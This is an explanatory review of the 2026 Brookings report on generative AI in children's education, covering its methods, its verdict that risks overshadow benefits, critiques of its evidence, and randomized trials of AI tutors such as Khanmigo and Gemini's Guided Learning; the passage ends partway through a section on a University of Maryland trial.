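# The 2026 Brookings report on AI in schools: its verdict, the usage figures set against it, and its recommendations

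## What the Brookings report is and how it was made

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code in response to a user's request. Most people first encountered it in ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Students soon began using it for brainstorming and tutoring, and often to do their thinking for them. Teachers, parents and researchers have argued ever since over whether it helps children learn. On January 14, 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C., published a 164-page report on the question. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* concludes that for now the risks of generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, who wrote the report, also produced slides with the same title, which cite a 2025 survey in which 91 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used generative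 AI in their personal lives.

### Authors, task force and funders

Mary Burns, Rebecca Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education, the Brookings unit that ran the study, and Karim is a student at the University of Virginia (Brookings, 2026). Brookings says the center's mission is to transform education systems so that every young person gains the skills to thrive. The center works on schooling worldwide, with staff from 25 countries and partners in more than 70. Its international work helps explain why the authors looked for evidence in 50 countries, when much of the public argument about AI in schools is American.

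The five lead authors worked with the Brookings Global Task Force on AI in Education. Brookings describes its members as education leaders and AI experts from governments, multilateral institutions, civil society, teacher organizations, philanthropy and business, along with grassroots networks of students and families. In *An AI Premortem*, published the same day as the report, task force member and educational technology scholar Punya Mishra (2026) thanked the lead authors for "orchestrating and conducting the work", which suggests that the task force mostly advised while the authors did the research and writing.

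Brookings' web page for the task force names no donor. The LEGO Foundation gave the center $24 million over four years, a period that covers the whole study. Brookings (2023) called the grant the largest in its history when announcing it in February 2023. Brookings as a whole also takes money from companies that sell AI. Its list of contributions for July to December 2025 places Amazon and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, in the $500,000 to $999,999 band (Brookings, 2026). Nothing in the list connects those gifts to the task force. If they had any influence, it was presumably toward a milder verdict than the one the report reached.

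### What the study covers

Burns and colleagues limited the report to generative AI and to children and youth under 18. They count seven kinds of product as generative AI in education, including lesson-planning tools for teachers, adaptive learning systems, general-purpose chatbots, assistive technology for students with disabilities, and AI companions, which are chatbots that serve as a friend or confidant. A planning tool used only by teachers has little in common with a companion that a 13-year-old confides in, yet the report gives a single verdict covering both. The boundary of the category is also unclear, because the report lists intelligent tutoring systems among the sources of benefit, and such systems used other forms of AI for years before ChatGPT existed.

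The report gives AI use at home as much weight as use in class. A member of the project's steering committee explained why: "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." A school can block chatbots on its network and still have students who use them every evening.

The authors justify this breadth with premises that come before any findings and that Brookings includes in its Chinese-language summary of the report, *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026). Children's thinking, social skills and emotional control develop together, so a chatbot that changes a child's friendships can change the child's learning too. Children also learn at school to cooperate, settle disagreements and live among people unlike themselves, so on this view an AI tool could raise test scores and still do harm.

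The remaining premise is that adopting technology does not by itself improve education. Brookings relies on a 2024 working paper by the economists Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper, who studied 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries. They found that the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018 lowered scores in mathematics, reading and science and weakened students' social ties and sense of belonging. This is a reason to doubt that new technology means progress, but the paper covers general internet access on phones, so it can't be used to predict what a carefully designed AI tutor would do.

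### The premortem

Brookings calls its study a premortem. Doctors carry out a postmortem to learn why a patient died, whereas a premortem is used to look for causes of failure before it happens. Brookings describes it as a thought experiment in which a team imagines a date some years ahead, such as 2035, and assumes that its project has failed. Members suggest possible causes, discuss how and why each might arise, and sort them into categories. They then work backward to the present, pick out the most serious risks and decide what to do about them now. Assuming failure makes doubts easier to voice because nobody first has to argue that the project might go wrong.

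The case for a premortem rests largely on experience with smartphones. When the center announced the task force in October 2024, in *The world needs a 'premortem' on generative AI and its use in education* (2024), it recalled that educators had welcomed the iPhone in 2007 as cheap access to information, with particular promise for students with disabilities. Distraction in class and worries about mental health dominated the discussion only later, when the phones were everywhere. The center did not want to wait five to ten years to discover similar problems with AI. Mishra makes a similar argument from personal experience, saying that educators, Mishra included, once focused on how to use social media in the classroom and gave little thought to what it might do to society.

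The argument about timing is stronger than the analogy with phones, which cannot establish that AI will follow the same path. The authors wanted to act before early norms and practices solidified. A study that followed eight-year-olds for a decade would not produce results until they had left school, and by then schools would have settled into habits and signed contracts. Adoption was also fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, and about 700 million people used it by August 2025.

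People asked to explain a failure will supply reasons for it. The authors also collected good news and set out six kinds of benefit beside six kinds of risk, but neither the premortem nor the study's guiding questions called for weighing one against the other. In the published wording, the Brookings task force asked what risks generative AI poses to children's education and then, "assuming these potential risks", what people could do to prevent them while getting the most from the benefits. The headline verdict is about whether the risks are larger than the benefits, so it needs support from outside the premortem. The authors base it on the nature of the risks, which they say undermine the development that children need before they can benefit from AI at all.

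### Interviews, studies and the Delphi panel

Brookings launched the task force in September 2024, during the United Nations General Assembly meetings in New York, and the premortem exercises began that December. Interviews, focus groups and consultations began in January 2025 and ended in September according to the authors' slides, or in October according to the task force's web page. A panel of experts answered questions between June and August, and the steering committee commented on a draft in September. Brookings published the report in January 2026 and issued the recommendations as a separate brief in March.

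Brookings most often says that the fieldwork had 505 participants in 50 countries. On their slides, Burns and colleagues list interviews with 226 students, parents and educators, focus groups with 71 experts, and consultations with 232 other people. Those numbers add up to 529, which is 24 more than the stated figure, and including the 21 members of the expert panel would bring the total to 550. The slides don't explain the difference. Perhaps 505 counts individuals, some of whom took part in more than one activity, but the slides label the figure "505 participations", which should include every repeat. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

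Adults supplied most of the testimony about what AI does to children. Under a chart of the risks that participants named, the authors list 117 teachers, 68 students, 41 parents and 72 experts. The teachers, students and parents add up to 226, the number of interviews. Brookings cites "over 500 students, teachers, parents, education leaders, and technologists", but the authors seem to have interviewed 68 students. Some of the people consulted may have been students too.

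The report also includes results from Brookings's own survey of 303 teachers in the United States and India. In *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*, the teacher who writes as fitzyhistory (2026) draws attention to the survey and rightly warns against generalizing from two countries.

The expert panel was a Delphi panel, a group of experts whom researchers question in several rounds, usually anonymously. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I*, a guide for teachers, explains that the organizers use the results of successive surveys to build a consensus on a complex subject. Anonymity keeps well-known or outspoken members from deciding the outcome. The 21 panelists were education leaders and AI specialists.

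Their influence is easiest to see in the advice on teaching. In the March brief, which has the same title as the report, Brookings credits a "Delphi panelist" with the idea that teachers should sort tasks into those where AI can support learning, such as drafting and revising, and those that call for human conversation and judgment. Another credited idea is a biology unit in which students debate genome editing using Stoic, utilitarian and other philosophical frameworks. These credits show that an expert proposed each idea but not how many of the other 20 agreed, which is what a Delphi panel is meant to find out.

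### What a study of this kind can show

A researcher can learn from interviews and expert panels what might go wrong, how it might happen, and what the people closest to children worry about. In fitzyhistory's reading of the chart of risks, for example, 65 percent of students named damage to thinking as the main risk, compared with 46 percent of parents, 44 percent of teachers and 18 percent of experts. Experts worried more about safety, which 27 percent of them put first, compared with 3 percent of parents and 6 percent of teachers. Test data would not have revealed these differences.

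The chart cannot support Fitzyhistory's further conclusion that students are the real experts on what AI does to learning and that the problem is bigger than adults realize. It shows which worry comes first in each group, but not how many children have lost a skill or how much of it they have lost. The experts' 18 percent may mean only that they were also worried about data breaches. A student who says that AI has made thinking unnecessary is reporting an experience, which may or may not show up in what that student can do without the tool.

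Researchers need a representative sample to estimate how common a harm is, but Brookings had only about ten participants per country (505 people in 50 countries). Measuring how large a harm is requires comparing similar groups of students, one with AI and one without, on a test that both later take unaided. The task force ran no such experiment. Its evidence about size comes from a review of more than 400 articles and studies by other people, which vary greatly in what they can prove.

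William Penuel, an education researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, raised this point in an outside review of the report. The National Education Policy Center published the review in March 2026 and summarized it in *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI*. Penuel praised the breadth of perspectives and research but found that the report does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, so readers can come away with different conclusions. This is a serious criticism because the report's verdict compares risks with benefits. A randomized trial and a teacher's anecdote can both belong in a list of possible harms, but they cannot count equally in judging whether the risks outweigh the benefits.

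In the Brookings summary, the authors write that rigorous long-term evidence on AI and students' learning is still scarce, so they focused on the experiences of children and the adults around them. They present the report as the start of a conversation and say that new developments would make parts of it outdated by the time it appeared.

Those developments have continued. The fieldwork ended in the autumn of 2025, so the interviewees were describing AI from that year or earlier. Some of the concerns will become outdated sooner than others. In *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools*, a Brookings podcast about the report, Winthrop put the accuracy of the average chatbot at "maybe about 70%", a figure that needs checking again with every new generation of models. The fear that children will let AI do their thinking would remain even if chatbots made no mistakes, because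 a chatbot that always gets the homework right gives a child less reason to do it. Such a chatbot could also be a better tutor.

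## Why the report says the risks overshadow the benefits

### The wording of the verdict

Brookings finds that "at this point in its trajectory", "the risks of utilizing generative AI in ...". The qualifier limits the verdict to the present. It also implies that people can change the trajectory, which Brookings links in its March 2026 brief to how people implement and use AI as well as to the technology itself.

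Brookings makes the claim more strongly in some documents than in others. In the March brief, it writes only that "potential risks" overshadow the benefits. In the Chinese summary, it writes that AI on its present course clearly does students more harm than good, and refers to damage that has already happened. The March wording is easier to defend because it requires only a plausible account of how harm could come about. Showing that AI already does more harm than good would require measurements of both, which Brookings mostly lacks.

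According to the Chinese summary, Brookings applies its warning about overreliance to young people who can use AI regularly. Children without internet access have a different problem, which the report lists under inequality.

### Six benefits and six risks

The first benefit Brookings lists is access. The Taliban has barred Afghan girls from formal schooling after the primary grades. One program for them has used AI to digitize the Afghan curriculum and turn it into lessons that girls receive over WhatsApp in Dari, Pashto and English, according to GBH's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026).

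AI also saves teachers time. British teachers who prepared lessons with ChatGPT saved 31 percent of their planning time, as fitzyhistory notes, and AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part II* puts the saving at 25 minutes a week. AI can improve learning outcomes, for example through AI textbook features that quiz readers and answer their questions. It can also personalize instruction, as when tutoring software adapts to a student's answers in real time. Brookings counts these last two as separate benefits, although personalization is valuable mainly because students may learn more from it.

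The last two benefits are accessibility and assessment. A teacher with many neurodivergent students told the Brookings researchers that AI helps these students plan and structure their work, and that they like being able to ask as many questions as they want. Another teacher described a platform that marked a student's exam and highlighted the areas she needed to work on.

AI can harm cognitive development because a student who hands an assignment to a chatbot skips the practice the assignment was meant to provide. As one student put it, "You don't need to (use) your brain." It can also affect social and emotional development. One parent feared that their son might come to trust an AI platform more than his own family with personal doubts. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study, Part III* gives an example of how trust within schools can suffer, in which a teacher relies on AI-detection software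 and wrongly accuses a student of cheating. AI also poses many safety risks, including the theft of personal information that students have typed into a chatbot.

Students can become dependent on AI and begin to feel that no work is good enough without its help, according to AVID Open Access. Inequality grows when wealthy schools buy more accurate products than the free versions poorer schools use. The Brookings report says that, perhaps for the first time in educational technology, "schools must pay more for accurate factual information".

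Fairness is listed as both a benefit and a risk, since AI can bring lessons to children who had none and can also widen the gap between rich and poor schools. Dependence is hard to separate from cognitive harm, because a student who can't work without AI has probably stopped practicing. The equal number of benefits and risks therefore reflects how the authors sorted their material, not which side is larger.

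AI saves teachers planning time, but students bear most of the risks. Students benefit from the saved time only if teachers spend it on them. Brookings expects teachers to do so, but a school could instead give each teacher a larger class.

### The argument in four premises

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction of Brookings's reasoning, based on its summary, web page and slides. Brookings does not set out that reasoning as a formal argument.

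1. The benefits come from narrow use, meaning limited use of AI within vetted content and sound teaching.
2. The risks come from wide use, meaning open-ended, unguided use of general chatbots and AI companions.
3. Children's present use is largely wide.
4. The risks damage capacities and relationships that children need in order to gain the benefits.

So, for now, the risks overshadow the benefits.

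If the first three premises are true, most children today are exposed to the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. The fourth makes the problem harder to fix. A school could otherwise make up for unguided chatbot use at home by adding a good AI tutor in class, but under the fourth premise the children who most needed the tutor would get less from it, because they would arrive with weaker skills and less trust in their teachers.

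Brookings states the first two premises cautiously, writing that benefits "appear to accrue" from narrow use and risks from wide use. Trials of AI tutoring can test the first premise, but some of the report's own examples fit this division poorly. According to fitzyhistory, chatbots have become emotional lifelines as well as tutors for isolated Afghan girls. Emotional support would ordinarily count as wide use, yet it appears here among the benefits. Narrow use can also cause harm. Hackers can steal student records from a carefully vetted learning platform, and a good AI tutor increases inequality if only wealthy schools can afford it.

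The first premise could also become true by definition. If "narrow" use includes sound teaching, a badly taught lesson with a vetted tool would not count as narrow, and no failure could count against the premise. The distinction is more useful when it is based on features an observer can check before knowing the results, such as whether the tool draws on approved material and whether a teacher chose the task.

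The third premise is about what children do. Brookings reports that they move easily between learning, communication and entertainment, often on the same platform and in the same session. This shows that children mix these uses, but not how much of their use is unguided. Most of the surveys on the authors' slides record only whether or how often young people use AI. In Australia, for instance, 94 percent of respondents aged 14 to 17 had used a generative AI tool "in any capacity", which could mean a companion app or an exercise that a teacher set.

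Brookings concludes that the risks of AI in schools overshadow the benefits largely because the risks "differ in nature" from the benefits. They undermine children's foundational development and may keep the benefits from being realized. The Brookings summary gives the example of trust between students and teachers. If AI weakens that trust, students can't get the full value of even well-designed AI materials, because those materials depend on students being willing to follow their teacher.

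*AI's future for students is in our hands*, a Brookings Institution commentary on the report, points out that students who lack basic knowledge are more likely to accept a chatbot's errors as fact. A student who has let AI do the history reading, for example, is less able to notice when it gets the history wrong. For the same reason, the commentary doesn't treat adults' success with AI as evidence about children. Professionals usually use AI to speed up work they have already mastered, so they can judge the result, whereas a 12-year-old may be handing over the practice through which people learn to do that.

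The fourth premise applies to some risks better than others. Weaker reasoning and lost trust clearly make AI harder to learn from, but a data breach may seriously harm a child without affecting the child's ability to learn. The premise also doesn't apply to some benefits, since a teacher can save 25 minutes on lesson plans regardless of how well the students think.

A larger difficulty is that Brookings says the risks "may" prevent the benefits from being realized, which supports only a conclusion about what may happen. To conclude that the risks overshadow the benefits today, Brookings needs evidence that wide use of AI is already damaging many children's capacities badly enough to matter.

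### The instructional core as a test

The four premises concern children's use of AI as a whole. To judge a single use, Brookings asks how it affects the instructional core, meaning the relations among learners, educators and content, with parents alongside. Winthrop had used the same model in 2020 work with Emiliana Vegas. A use of AI enriches learning if it increases participation in the core, strengthens the abilities of the people in it, or supports interaction among them. It diminishes learning if it does the opposite.

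AI increases participation when it brings lessons to children in remote areas or helps dyslexic students read their materials, and reduces it when it leaves students disengaged. For capabilities, Brookings contrasts a tool that helps second-language learners understand what they read with one that weakens children's critical thinking by doing their work. Assessments improve interaction when they help teachers respond to struggling students. Interaction suffers when there is suspicion between teachers and students, or when screen time replaces time children would have spent with one another.

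This is a better question for a school than whether AI is good or bad, because the answer can depend on how a product is used. A chatbot may strengthen a student's reasoning by asking the student to defend a thesis, or weaken it by writing the essay.

The test is less helpful when its parts give conflicting results. If a teacher uses AI to comment on essays, the teacher saves time and students get comments sooner, so capabilities may improve. But interaction suffers. According to AVID Open Access, students in the Brookings study disliked AI feedback and grades because automated responses made them feel that they weren't worth the teacher's time. The teacher still has to decide which effect matters more for that class, because the model has no rule for weighing them. The model also misses most privacy harms, because a company can misuse students' data without changing how they learn.

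### What "overshadow" means

"Overshadow" is a metaphor, and the evidence required to support it depends on how one reads it. A count of the harms and benefits that participants named, which is one possible reading, could not settle the matter, because a complaint about a chatbot's dull prose would count as much as an account of a child who has stopped seeing friends. The count would also depend on the questions, and in a premortem people are asked to name harms.

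Many readers have taken the verdict to mean that the risks are larger than the benefits. GBH used the word "outweigh" in its headline, and the National Education Policy Center used it when announcing its review. The Chinese summary also invites this reading, since it states that AI clearly does more harm than good. To support that reading, the authors would need an estimate of each effect, the number of children it reaches, and a way to compare unlike things, and there is no obvious way to weigh saved planning time against a teenager's loneliness.

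The report's explanation reads more like a claim about priority. It cites the nature of the risks and the possibility that they will block the benefits, and Fortune (2026) reported that the "qualitative nature" of the risks overshadows the potential benefits. fitzyhistory describes the benefits as additive and the risks as foundational. On this reading, adults should deal with the risks first because children can't gain much from AI until they do.

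The risks can differ in nature from the benefits without taking priority over them. A medicine's side effects usually differ in nature from its benefits, and many medicines are still worth taking. The argument also needs the fourth premise, that the risks damage what the benefits depend on. If that premise holds, the priority reading can be correct even if AI's benefits will eventually be larger than its harms. But that would not mean the average student is worse off today than a similar student without AI.

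### Penuel's objection

William Penuel's complaint that the report does not weigh evidence by quality or type applies most directly to its comparison of the size of the risks and benefits. Penuel directed evaluation research at a center of the research institute SRI International for 13 years, according to the biography printed with Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*. He is not an enthusiast for AI products. The National Education Policy Center (2025) quoted his essay on AI systems that seek to remove frustration and "productive struggle", which can be valuable for learning, and the Brookings report raises the same concern.

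The figures on teachers' time illustrate the objection, because the benefit looks modest in one study and very large in another. The planning study found a saving of 25 minutes a week. As AVID Open Access notes, the report also cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which teachers who used AI reported saving an average of 5.9 hours a week, about 14 times as much. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only lesson planning and the second covers teachers' work more generally. But the survey relies on teachers' estimates of how long their work would have taken without AI, which are easy to get wrong.

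The evidence of harm is just as mixed. One teacher told the researchers, "Students can't reason. They can't think. They can't solve problems." Fortune quoted this remark directly after the verdict. The teacher may be describing a real decline, but we can't tell from the remark whether AI caused it, or whether the same students would have reasoned any better in 2021.

Readers have drawn the different conclusions that Penuel warned about. fitzyhistory described the Afghan lessons and the time teachers save, but still concluded that the benefits remain largely theoretical while the harms are already here. AVID Open Access stressed that AI "can" diminish learning if students overuse it, and took the report to mean that there is still time for AI to have a positive effect overall. Mutantfrog's blog post *AI undermines education and even the Brookings Institution can see it clearly* leaves the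 qualifiers out of its title.

Brookings's stated aims are a reasonable defense for not ranking the evidence by quality. On its slides, Brookings describes the goal as assessing the current trajectory and says that the study should "not be the definitive word on AI's impact". The study is a premortem, which is supposed to catch problems before anyone can prove them. Ranking the evidence would also have favored the benefits, because some harms take longer to study. Researchers can measure planning time within a school term, but they need years to find out whether a child who relied on AI at nine has become a weaker reader at 15.

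This is a good reason to include weakly supported risks but a poor defense of comparing them with the benefits. The report could have marked each claim as resting on a trial, a survey or an interview without leaving any out, so that readers could see how much of the verdict depends on each kind of evidence. The Brookings Institution's *The world needs a premortem on generative AI* recalls that Thomas Edison expected electricity to free women from housework and did not foresee the new chores, such as vacuuming, that would come with it. Its lesson, that people should be cautious in the claims they make about technology, should also apply to claims of harm.

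Penuel's objection is weaker against the priority reading, which doesn't require adding up the risks and the benefits. That reading does need good evidence for the fourth premise, where grading the sources would have helped most. The National Education Policy Center also reports Penuel's criticism that the authors are reluctant to decide whether future benefits can outweigh current risks. The report's recommendations assume that the benefits are at least worth pursuing.

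### Conditions on AI use

Brookings does not ask schools to ban AI. Two of its 12 recommendations would make little sense under a ban, since one asks for AI tools that "teach, not tell" and another for new ways of financing access for those who lack it. The Brookings Institution's commentary recommends "carefully titrated AI use", meaning that teachers should know when to teach with AI and when to teach without it, and should use AI only where it enhances a student's effort rather than replaces it.

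The Brookings summary lists conditions under which technology is likely to help. Developers should build on the science of learning and act ethically, and schools and families should work together so that AI supports children's development. The tools should follow sound teaching methods and help maintain human relationships, such as those between teachers and students. Teachers and students should also understand how the technology can help and harm them. Brookings expects real gains with the least risk when all these conditions are met, which would be difficult for an ordinary school.

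Some lessons would still exclude AI. In the March brief, Brookings asks for "AI-resistant" teaching when necessary, with more conversation and work among classmates. It also supports limits on phones during the school day, except for teaching in schools that have no other technology.

The four premises also give schools a reason to set conditions on AI use rather than ban it. A ban would give up the narrow use that Brookings expects to produce the benefits, and it would not affect unguided use at home.

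## Narrow and wide use, and what trials of AI tutoring show

### Where narrow use ends

Brookings bases its verdict on a distinction between narrow use of AI, within vetted content and sound teaching, and wide use, which is open-ended and unguided. Winthrop has since given an example of each. In an interview with Vilcarino (2026), in *The Risks and Rewards of AI in School*, Winthrop described an interactive textbook that lets a child ask for another explanation after reading a paragraph several times without understanding it. In Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026), Winthrop described general chatbots that children use without guidance as "give-me-the-answer machines".

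The definitions and examples combine four features: what the tool is for, where its material comes from, whether an adult set the task, and whether the tool will simply supply the answer. The interactive textbook is narrow on all four and a teenager asking ChatGPT for an essay at midnight is wide on all four, but many real uses are mixed. Winthrop also lists among the benefits that a child with aphasia, a language disorder, can speak in class through a synthetic copy of their own voice. The child can say anything to anyone, so this benefit has little to do with vetted content.

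Winthrop sees the risk in general-purpose chatbots "not designed for learning", but written instructions alone can turn one into a tutor. A student can tell ChatGPT, for example, to act as a mathematics tutor, ask questions and hold back the answers. In *StudentBench* (2026), researchers built each AI tutor with two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for the tutoring itself. They randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on material for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate study. A general model can therefore tutor adults well. But a 13-year-old alone at home can cancel the instructions with one sentence, so this use stays narrow only as long as the student wants it to.

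A school-licensed chatbot that a student uses alone at home is a different kind of mixed case. The school may have checked the privacy terms and loaded its own course material, but it does not control what the student asks. This is narrow use if the tool and its content are the test, and wide use if supervision is. Brookings gives no rule for choosing between these tests. The choice matters because, according to Winthrop, ordinary, "not super motivated" students often use AI for shortcuts in their homework.

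A student can also try to make wide use of a tool that is narrow in every respect. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) examines messages from American middle school students to Khanmigo, an AI tutor that Khan Academy designed to give hints and ask questions instead of supplying answers. One student, in the paper's paraphrase, told the tutor to just give the answer because the question was already marked wrong and redoing it was pointless. If Khanmigo refuses and the student gives up, the student has still not practiced any mathematics.

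Judging a use by its separate features is therefore safer than judging it by the label. Tutoring is a fair test of the claim that narrow use brings benefits, because the report's lead author expects benefits there. Two weeks after the report came out, Burns (2026) argued in *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* that tutoring platforms can help students in many ways if designers build in safeguards.

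### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues came closest to a direct test of the distinction in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They ran it in 2023 with GPT-4, now an older model, and published it in 2025. Some classes practiced mathematics with a plain chatbot similar to ChatGPT. Others used the same model with instructions, based on teachers' advice, to give hints and withhold the solution. A comparison group practiced with books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

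During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the comparison group, and those with the guarded tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had AI. The guarded tutor group did about as well as those students, so Oreopoulos and Low write that the guidance "avoided the harm".

Both AI groups used the same underlying model and worked in class on problems from their course, with a teacher present, so neither the model's general ability nor the setting can explain why only one group did worse. The plain chatbot group had most of what Brookings asks of narrow use and still learned less, but it lacked a tool that held back the answer.

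The experiment supports the claim about benefits less well. The guardrails removed a harm, but students with the guarded tutor did not learn measurably more than classmates who had only books, even though they more than doubled their practice scores. Today's models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, which should help students who read the explanations but also makes copying more rewarding for those who don't.

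*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found much the same pattern in other research. It covered more than 800 papers available by October 2025, only 20 of which had strong causal evidence. Students did better on mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked without it. Tools with teaching guardrails looked more promising than general ones. The review found no high-quality causal study of students in American K-12 schools. Brookings published its verdict three months after the review's cutoff, so it had almost no trial evidence on American schoolchildren.

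### Lessons that teachers built around Gemini

The trials reported in 2026 used newer models and ran for longer. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. It enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads students toward an answer with questions. Those classes used it in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, and the others had ordinary lessons. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training.

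The teachers did much of the work. They set the aims of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, and had students work with Gemini in pairs on a shared device. The teachers then led a class discussion and summarized the main points. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests given before and after the trial and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, announced for Google DeepMind that students in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If 100 students were lined up from the lowest score to the highest, a gain of 0.258 would move a student from the middle, at about 50th place, to about 60th. That is a lot for eight weeks of lessons, though a parent might not notice it in one child's homework.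 The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488, equivalent to a move of between one and about 19 places.

The Google researchers also equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. This sounds much larger than ten places in a line because the conversion is based on a school year's progress in low- and middle-income countries, which is typically slow. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the nonprofit Accelerate equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning in an Arizona study. At that rate, the Sierra Leone gain would be about seven months. Comparing trials by "months of learning" can mislead unless the conversions match.

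This is good evidence for narrow use as Brookings defines it, since the definition includes sound teaching. It is weaker evidence about Gemini itself, because the Gemini classes also had devices, pair work and a fixed lesson structure, and the trial had no group that got those things without AI. The researchers write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and call the teachers' contribution essential. Students seemed to use the chatbot as intended. They focused on getting direct answers in 5 percent of conversations, and direct solutions made up about 2 percent of Gemini's messages.

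Students who started with stronger mathematics skills gained more, with the estimated effect rising by 0.195 for each standard deviation of initial skill. If this pattern holds across the whole range, a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06. The researchers acknowledge that educational technology often widens gaps in this way, and suspect weak reading and digital skills held some students back.

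Google developed the product, helped run the trial and published the result, so it had an interest in a positive finding. The researchers limited the room for bias by registering their analysis plan in advance and hiring outside testers. About a fifth of the students enrolled seem to have missed at least one of the two tests. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments in economics, lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel.

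*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team, Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial of an even narrower use. In it, 165 students at five British secondary schools chatted with a tutor when their answers revealed a misunderstanding. In some sessions, chosen at random, a person wrote the messages. In others, Google's model drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students in the AI sessions did at least as well as those tutored by a person without AI. The tutors presumably caught mistakes, but schools would have to keep paying them. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*, a research note on this trial and one other, raises the tradeoff between cost and personal connection with a human tutor.

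### Tutors that students could ignore

Oreopoulos and Low tested something closer to what an American school would buy. Over two school years, they followed students at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who were behind in mathematics and already attended a daily small-group remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the session on Khan Academy's practice exercises, with Khanmigo available in a chat window. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which at 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software without a conversational tutor.

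The researchers measured progress with MAP, a standardized mathematics test that the district gives every student three times a year. Students in the Khan Academy grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. Gains of that size would move a student up two or three places in the line of 100 students. The first-year effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

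Even this small gain may not come from the AI. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0072 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor found an average gain of 0.0047 per hour, and 0.0086 in the classrooms where students mastered the most skills for the time they practiced. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the test results can be explained without the AI tutor.

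The message records suggest why. Although 96 percent of students wrote to Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages took little thought. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13 percent were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a reasoning step. The bare answers are hard to interpret because students naturally reply briefly when a tutor asks short questions.

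Philip Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for "a keen, engaged student" but that most students don't use it that way. In January 2026 Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default to make the tool easier to reach, but the researchers could not detect any change in how often students wrote to it.

Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, reads the paper more favorably in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, stressing a larger gain of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. Many students left the remedial program as they improved, and the larger figure estimates the effect on those who were still in it during the second year. The estimate assumes that students who left kept no benefit from their earlier practice, so it is too high if they did. It also measures the effect of the whole program, so it doesn't isolate the AI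 tutor's effect any more than the smaller figure does. Khan notes that Khan Academy did not design or run the study. The Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab funded it, and Khan Academy supplied the usage data.

Students often use AI tutors very little. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which students in one district used an AI tutoring program for about two minutes a week and students in another for about five, though the schools had expected two 30-minute sessions. Researchers had already found that as few as 5 percent of students use older educational software as its makers recommend.

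Teachers may be able to change this. Barshay describes a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle schoolers in Deer Valley, Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. The half of students who solved at least two problems a week later scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the state's year-end test than similar students who used the site less or not at all. But the study did not randomly assign students to use the site, and students who practice more may simply be keener on mathematics. Accelerate, which commissioned the study, hopes to pay for a randomized trial.

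*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a smaller experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), points in the same direction. The most encouraging results on a later test came when the researchers built the AI tutor into a routine that required students to master each exercise, though the gains were only marginally significant. They conclude that the tutor's value depends on a structure that gets students to learn from their mistakes. In Tennessee, by contrast, a student who made a mistake could move on without asking for help.

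### A university tutor and lower grades

The trial that fits Brookings's distinction worst took place at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in the fall of 2025. They randomly assigned half the instructors to add an AI study assistant to their courses, while the others taught the same or similar courses without it. The university had built the assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and connected it to its online course system, where instructors chose the materials it drew on.

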